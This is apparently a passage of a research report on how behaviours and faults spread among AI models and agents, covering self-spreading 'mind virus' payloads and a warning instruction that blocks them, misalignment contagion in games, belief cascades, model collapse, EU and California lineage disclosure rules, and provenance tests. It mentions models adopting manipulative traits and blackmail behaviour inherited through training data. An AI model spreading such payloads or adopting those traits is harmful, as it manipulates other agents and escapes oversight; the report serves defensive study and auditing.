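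The strongest protection was a paragraph in an agent's instructions that described self-spreading ideas and told the agent not to comply with them. It stopped the action payloads completely, and in many cases the warned agent persuaded the other to delete the message. The researchers tried to evolve payloads that could get past the warning, but after 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond one step. However, they ran this test only on Claude Haiku 4.5, and all their payloads relied on open instructions to spread. The warning might do little against an influence that neither agent notices, such as the subliminal signals described in the previous section.

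Evidence from real use is consistent with this. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million posts on Moltbook and found about 2,000 that tried to start something like a mind virus. In the largest case, seven accounts posting in near lockstep produced most of the traffic, and nearly all the other accounts stopped when they did. They conclude that the risk is real but currently limited, because effective payloads take effort to make, defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) also work against these payloads, and an attacker who controls one agent on a shared machine rarely needs the others. They expect this to change if companies run many specialised agents, because the agent with valuable permissions may then be several steps from the outside world.

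### Influence without an instruction to spread

A planted instruction to recruit others is a special case, because agents also influence one another while they bargain, compare answers or grade work. Three experiments from 2026 measured this influence, all in settings far more artificial than the coding team's.

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, ran over 3,500 three-player games in which each player could cooperate with or betray the others. Each game had five rounds, with a short chat and a decision in each round. Before and after play, the researchers gave one player with default instructions a questionnaire on 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). In some games, all three players had the default instructions. In others, the researchers told one opponent to win by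 any means, including lying, and told the other to value cooperation.

The table shows how the default player's Machiavellianism score changed, in percentage points. The last two columns cover games with mixed opponents in which the researchers also added reminders at every turn.

| Model | All players default | Mixed opponents | Instructions repeated | Instructions plus own traits repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
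| Llama-3.3-70B | +6 | +36 | +45 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 | +38 | −2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 | +7 | −19 |

The first column is the control, with no malicious player. DeepSeek's score still rose by 14 points there, so more than half of its 25-point rise against a malicious opponent could come from the competitive game itself. For Llama, the malicious opponent seems to account for most of the change. Changing the opponents hardly affected the other two models, so what Chang and colleagues call "misalignment contagion" describes two of the four models.

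Repeating the default player's instructions made the problem worse. They described the model as a competitive game player and didn't mention kindness or honesty, so repeating them may simply have reinforced competitive behaviour. Adding statements that matched the traits the model had shown before the game worked much better. However, the experiment measured questionnaire answers, and it is evidence only for the first step of contagion because it didn't test whether a changed player went on to change anyone else.

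In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied evaluation records. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek, chose among five ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. A second agent picked the better of two answers from the first, which then became slightly more likely to use the winning style again. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the first agent's mix of styles had moved. Multiplying the measured influences along a chain of three such links gave about 1% of the original effect. When every agent judged every other, all three became slightly less varied in style. Replacing a single judge with a committee of three reduced the influence of evaluation by 69%.

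The experiment describes a plausible channel, but these numbers don't establish how strong it is. When Liu replaced the judges with coin flips, the agents' styles still drifted. In one comparison they drifted by 0.134 on average, against 0.202 with real judges, and in another they drifted slightly more than with real judges. Neither difference was statistically significant. Liu also classifies a network as prone to cascades if a summary number for its table of influences exceeds 1, but the way the paper constructs the table makes that number exceed 1 whenever any influence is positive. Even the coin-flip table scored about 1.19. When everyone judged everyone, variety fell by only 0.9% to 1.6%.

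In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told a small model that some number of its ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, then measured the probability that it would accept the claim too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve. It rose little with the first few peers, sharply with the next few, and then levelled off. A plausible claim needed the support of about three experts, or more than nine unreliable sources, to reach a 50% chance of acceptance.

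They then placed 30 such agents on a network and added permanent believers, which never changed their views. Establishing a belief took considerable pressure, but once every agent held it, they kept it even after the researchers removed all the permanent believers. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claim, presumably because such a claim is hard to accept alone but easy to keep when every neighbour agrees. On this evidence, preventing a false belief takes much less effort than removing it.

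That seems to conflict with the mind-virus experiments, where a warned agent often cured its partner. The difference may be that the warned agent offered reasons, while the agents in the belief study saw only how many peers agreed. The standard instructions also helped to produce the curve, because they told the agent to go along with a claim once enough trusted peers accepted it, unless it was clearly false. Agents with more sceptical instructions never accepted anything. Banerjee and Moghaddas got the same pattern with a second small model and with claims about commute times, but neither kind of claim resembles a decision an agent makes at work.

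### A reproduction number for agents

Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. A simple version for agents is

R = contacts per adopter × chance that a contact adopts

Suppose each adopter contacts five other agents and each has a 30% chance of adopting. Then R, the average number of new adopters each adopter produces, is 5 × 0.30 = 1.5. Starting from one adopter, the first round adds 1.5 on average, the second adds 2.25, and the tenth adds about 58. If a warning cuts the chance of adoption to 2%, R falls to 5 × 0.02 = 0.1, and ten outbreaks that each start with one adopter would together produce about one more. These inputs are illustrative. An idea tends to grow when R is above 1, which Papadopoulos and colleagues express as each adopter meeting more than 1/p others, where p is the chance of adoption. They measured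 p at 55% for messages saved in the instruction file, where two contacts are enough for growth, and at 17% for ordinary files, where it takes six.

The formula is useful for rough planning. If contacts are random, R falls below 1 once just over a third of agents carry the warning, because the average chance of adoption then drops below 20%. A few test runs in which the behaviour doesn't spread are weak evidence that R is below 1. Even with R at 1.5, the first adopter persuades none of its five contacts about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17).

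But the formula assumes that every contact is new and that each exposure has the same independent chance of success. The first assumption fails in real teams. In a tightly connected group, an adopter's contacts are also each other's contacts, so many of them will already have adopted the behaviour. If three of the five have, only two remain, and R falls from 1.5 to 0.6. The behaviour spreads quickly through such a group at first, then slows as it runs out of agents that haven't adopted it.

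The S-shaped curve violates the second assumption, and clustering can then have the opposite effect. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of adopting an idea when one peer endorses it but a 60% chance when three do. A test with single exposures gives R = 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, and the idea looks harmless. Yet in a close-knit team where three members already hold the idea, every other member hears it from all three and has a 60% chance of adopting it. In Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulations, belief in claims near the tipping point reached 67% of agents on a clustered network and 43% on a mostly random one with the same number of links.

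Clustered networks are more dangerous than random ones only under some conditions. Wan, Riedl and Lazer's *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (2024) compares the wider reach of random links with the repeated exposure that clustered links provide. Clustered networks outperform random ones by 5% or more only if reinforcement from peers at least doubles the basic chance of adoption, and even that isn't always enough. Studies of people rarely find effects that strong. The agents in the belief study went from almost never adopting to almost always adopting, which is close to the best possible case for clustering.

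A single adoption rate also hides differences between agents with few and many contacts. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share political posts. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 contacts did, the same fraction, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Content mattered most when the social signal was weak. When one of three contacts shared a post, agents shared the one about gun rights 82% of the time and each of the other three at most 23% of the time.

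Baumann and Starnini measured one agent's response to every relevant combination of contacts and shares, and could then predict how far a post would spread through the whole network and its approximate tipping point. An auditor might test a worrying trait the same way before anyone connects the agents, varying the number of peers and the content. However, the agents in this study used one small model and had no memory of earlier exchanges. Real agents accumulate history, so the test would need to account for it.

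### From conversations to training data

Developers already train models on recordings of agents at work, so an idea that dies out with one team of agents could reappear in models that never communicated with them. Papadopoulos and colleagues identify this as a slower way for ideas to spread, through a loop that could reinforce itself.

Wang (2026), in *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, offers a theory of that loop. It treats datasets and models as two populations. Contaminated models add synthetic text to datasets, and contaminated datasets affect the models trained on them. The aim is to explain model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train repeatedly on model-written text. In this model the reproduction number is

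R₀ = √( β_D β_M / [(γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)] )

D stands for datasets and M for models. β_D is the rate at which contaminated models contaminate datasets, and β_M is the rate at which contaminated datasets contaminate models. The γ terms are the rates at which people clean datasets or retrain models on clean data, and the μ terms are the rates at which datasets and models go out of use. The formula has a square root because R₀ is the average growth per step, and a full cycle takes two steps, from data to model and back to data.

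With Wang's baseline monthly rates, the calculation is

R₀ = √( 0.216 × 0.340 / [(0.099 + 0.02)(0.060 + 0.03)] ) ≈ 2.62

R₀ is 1.10 in an optimistic scenario and 6.63 in a pessimistic one. Wang presents all three values as illustrations, because the inputs come from rough public estimates and nobody has measured R₀ for the real ecosystem. The formula is more useful for comparing remedies. Contamination dies out if either side of the loop weakens enough, and over the ranges Wang considered, the rate of detecting and removing contaminated data affected R₀ most. Even so, in the baseline scenario the removal rate would have to rise about eightfold, from 0.10 to 0.80, to bring R₀ below 1 if nothing else changed.

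Wang also trained chains of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on mixtures of real text and synthetic text from the previous generation. With only synthetic text, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts real writing) rose from 33.5 to 126.9 over seven generations. When half the text was real, it reached only 35.9. Drawing the synthetic half from five models instead of one made no detectable difference.

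Real text may not dilute a specific trait as well as text does in Wang's model, since only a few of Gemini's answers were enough to raise blackmail in Google DeepMind's experiments. A dataset that counts as clean in Wang's model could therefore still pass on a trait. To apply the theory to a particular trait, researchers would have to measure how often the trait enters datasets and how readily a new model picks it up from them.

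When mind viruses kept their content over many steps, it was mostly because agents copied them word for word. Developers who train on agent logs can find these copies with a simple search for repeated passages, which worked on Moltbook. An idea that each agent restates in its own words would be much harder to filter out.

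## Disclosure of the models and data behind a model

If an auditor finds a fault in B, the easiest way to find C and D is to read what their developers have published. EU law now requires many AI companies to name the models they started from and the models whose outputs they trained on, and some have published long lists. But the rules don't cover several common ways for one model's outputs to reach another. A developer who trained on a rival's model without permission also has good reason not to disclose it.

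### What the EU requires companies to publish

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The company that places such a model on the EU market, called its *provider*, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that every provider must fill in, including providers of free and open-source models.

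Two parts of the form concern lineage. The "model dependencies" part requires a provider to name any general-purpose model already on the EU market that it modified, and to link to that model's summary if one exists. The "synthetic data" part requires it to state whether it or a contractor created data to train the model directly on another model's outputs, for example by distillation. If a general-purpose model on the market produced the data, the provider must name it. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, the provider only has to give some information, such as a general description of their training data.

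Applied to the four-model example, the form gives this result:

| Link | What the provider must publish | When the link goes missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B and A to C, through shared weights | A's name | A was never on the EU market, or the developer doesn't count as a provider |
| B to C and B to D, through training on outputs | B's name | B's outputs arrived in a public dataset, a web crawl or user data |
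| B's agents and D's agents, through messages | Nothing | Always, unless a model later trains on the messages |

The form lets a provider leave a public dataset unnamed even if it is big enough to give a model a trait. If someone has already collected B's answers in a free public dataset, D's provider reports it with its other public datasets and must name only the "large" ones, which make up more than 3% of the public data of the same type, such as text. A provider that trained on 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) of public text therefore has to name only datasets above 300 billion tokens. The 10,000 answers in Google DeepMind's experiments on blackmail and date confusion would come to about 10 million tokens if each answer had 1,000, and datasets of that size can give a model a trait.

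There is also a gap in the disclosure of user data. A provider must describe the products that collected the data, but not the models whose messages appear in it. Recordings of agents at work could therefore enter a model's training without a visible link to the models behind those agents.

The Commission's notice is mostly about copyright, data protection and other legal rights, and the Commission did not design the form for tracing faults. The notice mentions distillation as a matter of fair competition, because companies may want to know how others have used their models.

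### Who counts as the provider after a modification

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes the provider of the result only if the change is large enough. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the rough threshold at more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so C's developer would usually have nothing to publish, even though C has A's weights and learned from B.

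A company above the threshold reports only the data it used for the modification and the name of the model it modified. To learn about the original model's training, a reader has to find that model's summary. If every provider published a summary, a reader could reconstruct much of a lineage by going from one summary to the next, but if one were missing, the reader couldn't use the summaries to trace the lineage any further back.

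Providers that continue training a model must update its summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change. The Commission doesn't specify whether a new teacher model counts as such a change. If it doesn't, a model could learn from a faulty teacher in January and its summary might not mention the teacher until July.

### What goes only to regulators, and when the rules apply

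Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Annex XI of the Act requires this documentation to cover, among other things, the training methods, the origin of the training data, and how the provider selected and filtered that data. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate, more limited set of information. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

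The confidential documentation is therefore the natural place for the filtering rules and training settings that an auditor of C or D would need. But Annex XI covers the origin of data only in general terms and doesn't mention teacher models, so a provider could argue that it doesn't have to list each teacher model.

The duty to publish a summary began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus agreement changed other parts of the Act but not that date, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the form correctly but won't check whether the provider used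 particular works.

Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They may leave gaps in their disclosures if they explain why the information is unavailable or too hard to retrieve. This matters for tracing lineage because many current models descend from older ones. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* warns that companies could call new models "updates" to old ones to get the later deadline.

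### How many providers comply

ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (March 2026) reported that only four providers had published anything in the first months, all with small or open-source models. The AI Accountability Lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin.

The number of public summaries rose quickly around the time enforcement began. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The lab says the AI Office is now investigating compliance.

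These counts don't give a compliance rate because one summary can cover a whole family of models, while the list of missing summaries lists each model separately. That list is also preliminary, and Moonshot and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, appear in neither count.

Even published summaries can be hard to find. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act Training Transparency* that there is no central register, and the AI Accountability Lab found some summaries only by accident. The lab found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. One summary might be enough if the two models share a base model, but outsiders can't tell whether they do.

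The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). Most large American developers get a C or C+ for transparency and lower grades for usefulness. But the lab's main concern is whether copyright holders and others can exercise their rights, and a summary can be good for that purpose while revealing little about lineage.

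### Three summaries and the links in them

Apertus 1.5, a family of open models from Switzerland, has some of the lab's best grades. Yet the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists no outside model as a parent or teacher. The institute wrote "N/A" under dependencies and ticked "Yes" for synthetic data, but didn't name any model that produced the data. Its public datasets include a billion-scale collection of images with rewritten captions. A model almost certainly wrote the captions, but image descriptions count as enrichment on the form, so the institute didn't have to name that model under synthetic data. The institute has published its training data and code, or promised to, so a determined reader may eventually find the teacher models there.

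OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) names GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data. That would have been a useful clue to the goblin habit, though not to the reward behind it. OpenAI also used other internal and third-party models, which the summary doesn't name.

OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 is not a fine-tune of a prior model. The disclosure form only covers modifications of models already on the market, so this statement doesn't clearly rule out that GPT-5.5 shares an unreleased checkpoint with another model. A shared checkpoint matters because hidden traits pass most easily between models that come from the same one.

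NVIDIA gives far more detail. For Nemotron Nano v2 12B VL, which handles images and video, the company names the language model on which this one was built and six outside teacher models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, so a reader can trace all seven links between models. For the newer Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family, NVIDIA names more than 60 outside models and 11 internal teachers, each with its own speciality.

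But NVIDIA gives a single list of teachers for the whole Nemotron family. If someone found a fault in Kimi K2.5, one of the teachers, a reader would know that some Nemotron models might share it but not which ones. The only OpenAI models on the list are the two open gpt-oss models, but NVIDIA's public datasets include WildChat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. NVIDIA followed the form in listing such datasets separately from the teachers. If it trained on ChatGPT's replies, ChatGPT's models are also among Nemotron's teachers.

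| Summary | Starting models named | Teachers named | Lab's grades (transparency, usefulness) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apertus 1.5 | None | None | B+, A+ |
| GPT-5.5 | None, as OpenAI says it is not a fine-tune | GPT-5.4 | C+, D+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano, for two of the models | More than 60 outside, 11 internal | B, C+ |

With a summary like NVIDIA's, an auditor could find B in a list of D's possible teachers, but the list would also include dozens of models that may have had nothing to do with D. With one like the Apertus summary, the auditor would know only that D had a teacher. A better form would require a separate list of teachers for each model, including those whose outputs came from public datasets, at least where the provider knows which models they were.

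### California's weaker rule

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. They must disclose whether they used synthetic data, but not which models produced it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes OpenAI's full response on this point: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." The EU's more specific form later drew more information from OpenAI, which named GPT-5.4 in its summary.

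The law's definition of a developer includes a company that substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it. This could cover C's developer, which the EU rule usually would not. However, Shen and colleagues read the final amendments as leaving the duty with the original developer.

Enforcement is also weaker than in the EU. AB 2013 doesn't make any agency responsible for it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to rely on a general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private parties would have to show that the failure to disclose cost them money, and they couldn't collect penalties. The law also sets no standard format for disclosures, and Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services.

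A newer California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and a report with each new frontier model. It doesn't require them to list training data or teacher models.

### How quickly records disappear on Hugging Face

Most derivative models come from people who have no legal duty to publish a summary and whose records are voluntary. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how well one kind of record survives in derivative models: licence restrictions on harmful uses, such as surveillance or malware. In October 2025 they collected 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face and identified just over a million links between models and their parents. They then checked whether models made from 1,916 original models with such restrictions still displayed any.

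The share that did so halved every 1.31 derivation steps. The fitted curve is

share remaining after *h* steps = 2^(−h/1.31)

This gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. If C's licence carried a restriction, and one person fine-tuned C, another compressed the result and a third merged that into another model, the final model would have about a one-in-five chance of still displaying the restriction.

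Xu and colleagues also measured how often the public evidence was good enough to determine which restrictions applied. A clearly permissive licence counts as good evidence, but a missing licence doesn't, and nor does a clear licence on a model with an undocumented ancestor. By this measure, 38% of models were auditable after one step and 9% after seven. The share sometimes rose above 50% between the second and fourth steps, perhaps because people prefer to build on well-documented models.

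The "governance horizon", the first step at which the auditable share falls to 20% or less, is seven steps. Raising the threshold to 40% shortens the horizon to one step, so the seven-step figure shouldn't reassure anyone who wants reliable records for most derivatives.

Software packages have better records than AI models do. On PyPI, the main library of Python packages, licence restrictions also weakened over the first two steps but then levelled off. Xu and colleagues credit this to the machine-readable files in which developers declare what each package depends on. A package usually won't work if its developer leaves a necessary dependency out of that file, whereas failing to mention a model's parent doesn't affect how well the model works.

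### Inheritance rules and mandatory declaration

Xu and colleagues simulated what would happen if Hugging Face repaired the missing records. Under an inheritance rule, a model without a licence takes the strictest terms found among its ancestors. Under mandatory declaration, such a model inherits a licence status where possible, and otherwise the platform treats it as restricted. The table shows the average governance horizon, in steps, for different levels of enforcement.

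| Share of undocumented models the rule reaches | Inheritance | Mandatory declaration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Inheritance has almost no effect until enforcement is nearly complete, because many undocumented models have no documented ancestor to inherit from. Mandatory declaration resolves those cases too. The figures for 75% are rough because individual simulations ranged from seven or eight steps to over 30, depending on which models the rule applied to.

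This result doesn't carry over fully to lineage. A platform can assign a strict licence to a model with no known history, but it can't decide which other model taught that model. The closest equivalent would be to require every developer to name a model's parents and teachers or declare them unknown. This would at least distinguish developers who don't know the answer from those who never considered the question. An auditor could then test models of unknown ancestry more thoroughly.

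The study tracks licence terms, not behaviour, so the half-life of 1.31 steps does not measure how far a trait travels. A restriction drops out of the record when someone leaves a field blank, regardless of the model's weights. The study may also make records look better than they are, because it takes most of its links from developers' descriptions of their own models and leaves out datasets entirely. If D's developer trained on a public dataset of B's answers, or didn't mention B, the link between B and D would not appear.

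### Trade secrets and the three disclosure fallacies

Companies often object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block AB 2013 on this ground and argued that the law would give competitors a "roadmap" to its training methods. It also argued that the law unconstitutionally forces it to speak.

The objection is weak against publishing a list of names. NVIDIA named dozens of teachers without revealing how much data came from each or how it combined them, and the EU form doesn't require those details. The objection is stronger against disclosing the records most useful to an auditor, such as the prompts, filtering rules and training settings, because these come close to being a recipe. It seems reasonable to keep the names public and give these records only to a regulator or an auditor bound to secrecy. Signed build records could add evidence that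 the developer really used the process it disclosed.

Shen and colleagues support transparency but think that current laws rest on three fallacies, which they also call gaps.

The *specification gap* is the mismatch between a disclosure law's goal and the information the law requires. For example, if a developer only has to disclose that it used personal data, people can't find out whether theirs was included. Similarly, if the goal is to find every model exposed to a faulty teacher, a list of teachers for a whole model family is too coarse, and a list that omits public datasets is incomplete. Lawmakers could fix this by stating the goal and then working out which fields an auditor would need.

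The *enforcement gap* is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone checks. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosure with American food labels. In 1994, random samples showed that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but regulators later stopped random sampling. The EU avoids part of this problem because it has a standard form, a responsible office and substantial fines. It still has to detect false statements, and omissions are the hardest to find. An auditor with access to the data can confirm that a listed teacher model generated some of it, but showing that no other teacher did is much harder.

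The *impact gap* is the gap between disclosure and any change in what companies do. Few consumers will read a training summary, and those who do may find that every competing model has similar origins. When American food companies had to disclose sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it, since they risked little by over-reporting. AI developers could likewise list every model they have used, which would protect them without helping anyone. This criticism is weaker for lineage disclosure than for consumer information, because the main readers would be auditors and other developers, who would have a clear use for the list whenever an incident report identified a fault in one of the teacher models.

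### The incentive to hide a teacher

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

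Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). NVIDIA's summary partly supports them, because it shows an American company openly listing teacher models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But anyone can download most of NVIDIA's teacher models, while the American complaint is about closed services whose owners restrict distillation. One US official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

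Whoever is right, the dispute gives developers a strong reason to leave teachers out of their records. If D's developer names B in a public summary, B's developer gains written evidence of a broken contract and can cut off access or sue. Shen and colleagues describe the same problem with copyright, where a company may prefer the penalty for poor disclosure to the larger liability that honest disclosure would bring. They also point out that companies might avoid forbidden teachers if they knew they would have to name them. This deterrent works only if omissions are likely to be discovered.

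Suppose D's developer has an annual turnover of €1 billion and leaves B out of its summary. The maximum fine is €30 million. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the expected fine is at most €3 million, which may be much less than the cost of losing access to B or fighting a lawsuit. Raising the chance of detection to one in two would increase the expected fine as much as multiplying the maximum fine by five, and would also give auditors more accurate records.

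Regulators could weaken the incentive by letting developers name a disputed teacher in confidence. The AI Office would then know which models to check if B proved faulty, and B's developer would not learn of the breach from a public document. Many American companies would object to a regulator keeping that secret, but without confidential disclosure, nobody outside D's developer might know about the link.

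Until something like this exists, published records will tend to list the teacher models that developers had permission to use and omit the others. A teacher's absence from the record is therefore weak evidence that it wasn't used, especially if it belongs to a rival whose terms forbade that use. Auditors investigating such cases need evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's account, such as fingerprints from the models.

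## Technical tests of which models are related

Fine-tuning usually leaves much of a model's internal structure in place, so an auditor can often recognise a descendant of A even if its developer denies the connection. Training on another model's answers leaves much fainter evidence. Ancestry tests are therefore good at linking B and C to A but much less reliable at showing that D learned from B.

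### Comparing weights

The simplest test measures how far apart the corresponding weights of two models are. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights and usually stays near them, while models with separate random starting weights are not expected to match. The auditor needs both complete sets of weights, which for a closed model means getting them from the developer.

The raw distance between two models' weights is hard to interpret. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which some related models were further apart than some unrelated ones, so no cut-off can avoid both false positives (links that don't exist) and false negatives (real links that the test misses). A developer can also disguise a copy by reordering its hidden units, the small computing elements inside each layer. The copy still gives the same answers, but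 its weights no longer line up with the original's.

Distance also can't show which model came first. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, designed a test of whether one model is the direct parent of another. It is also meant to catch people who falsely present a related model as the parent of a popular one to take credit for it. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent had before training, which gives a third network that represents what fine-tuning changed. If the parentage is real, the parent's responses to a set of test inputs, converted to vectors, should roughly equal the child's plus the third network's. Shang and colleagues present this as a necessary condition, so failing the test counts against direct descent, but passing doesn't prove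 it. The auditor also needs the parent's starting weights, which usually only its developer has.

### Comparing outputs

An auditor who can only send questions to a model has to judge whether it is related to another by comparing their answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena send the same short random prompts to a suspected parent and child, and calculate the share of prompts on which both produce the same next token. They do the same for the child and unrelated "control" models. They infer a link only if the child agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with every control.

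Suppose C agrees with A on 45% of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 38%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 7-point gap is 3.2 standard errors. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 tries, which is strong enough evidence even after correcting for the comparison of C with ten controls.

On more than 600 small public models, 90% to 95% of the links that the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. With more prompts, the test found more of the real links but also reported more false ones, because it began to detect slight similarities that had other causes. For example, two medical models may agree often because both are about medicine. The choice of controls matters for the same reason. With only four randomly chosen controls in a varied collection of models, fewer than 10% of the reported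 links were real.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes instead, much as scholars do to work out which manuscripts were copied from which. It starts with 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and keeps 40 on which the source model consistently picks a particular wrong answer that an unrelated model rarely picks. The suspect model then answers each question with the options in four different orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the source's mistake. The auditor needs the source's probabilities to choose the questions, but only text answers from the suspect.

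At a setting that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of related ones. It also worked when prompt formats differed. Across all pairs, a related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 96.7% of the time with Stemma and 55.6% with the older next-token test, where 50% is chance. Much of the gap arose because many comparisons were between a base model given plain text and a descendant given chat-formatted prompts. When every model received plain text, the next-token test did slightly better on this measure, at 98.8% against Stemma's 96.5%.

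A 1% false-positive rate is still a problem for large searches. If an auditor screened 10,000 models and 50 of them descended from A, Stemma would find about 44 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 100 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would be real descendants. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing enforcement on a score alone. They didn't test Stemma against developers who try to evade detection, for example by retraining a model on MMLU questions to change its mistakes.

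### Testing for independence

Independence tests assume that two models are unrelated and calculate the probability that unrelated models would match at least as strongly as these two do. This probability is called a *p-value*.

Zhu and colleagues apply this idea to weights. Hidden units start with random weights, and ordinary training treats them all alike, so their order has no meaning. If two models had independent starts, the tenth unit in one is no more likely to resemble the tenth unit in the other than any other unit. If one model descends from the other, most units still resemble their counterparts. The test has four steps:

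1. In each layer, pair every unit in one model with a unit in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall.
2. Measure how well the pairing preserves the original order, using the rank correlation r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units and d is the difference in position within each pair.
3. Convert r to a p-value for the layer.
4. Combine the p-values from all layers.

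If every unit pairs with its counterpart, every d is zero and r is 1. With ten units, a random pairing would match all of them once in about 3.6 million tries, and real layers have thousands of units.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs among 21 models that share the architecture of Meta's Llama 7B. The p-value was effectively zero for each of the 69 related pairs, even though one descendant had trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the amount used for Llama 2. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2. It didn't link two models that the researchers had trained in nearly the same way on the same data but from different random starting weights.

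The auditor sets the false-positive rate by choosing the p-value that counts as a match. False negatives occur if a developer reorders the hidden units, and the test can't compare models with different architectures. A second version of the test handles both cases. It pairs the two models' hidden units twice, using a different part of each layer each time, and checks that the pairings agree, since reordering affects both parts equally. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by cutting down Llama 3.1-8B, and Zhu and colleagues used this version to identify which blocks Meta had probably kept. It doesn't guarantee an exact error rate, though its results on 141 unrelated pairs of models looked much like those of a test that does.

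*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents an exact test that doesn't need the suspect model's weights. It works because language models tend to remember text from late in their training slightly better than text from early on. The auditor measures the probability that the suspect assigns to each of the source model's training examples, then calculates the correlation between those probabilities and the order in which the source model saw the examples. Because developers normally shuffle training data at random, a model unrelated to that training run should show no correlation.

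The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With 10,000 examples, a correlation of 0.01 is about one standard error from zero and could easily be chance. With a million, it is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models fine-tuned from the open Pythia and OLMo families, and the test gave p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse at predicting ordinary text.

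An exact test with a cut-off of 10⁻⁸ is far better suited to mass screening. Across 10,000 unrelated models, the chance of any false alarm would be about one in 10,000. The main drawback is that the auditor needs the source model's training data in the order it was used, which few companies would publish. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of this, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

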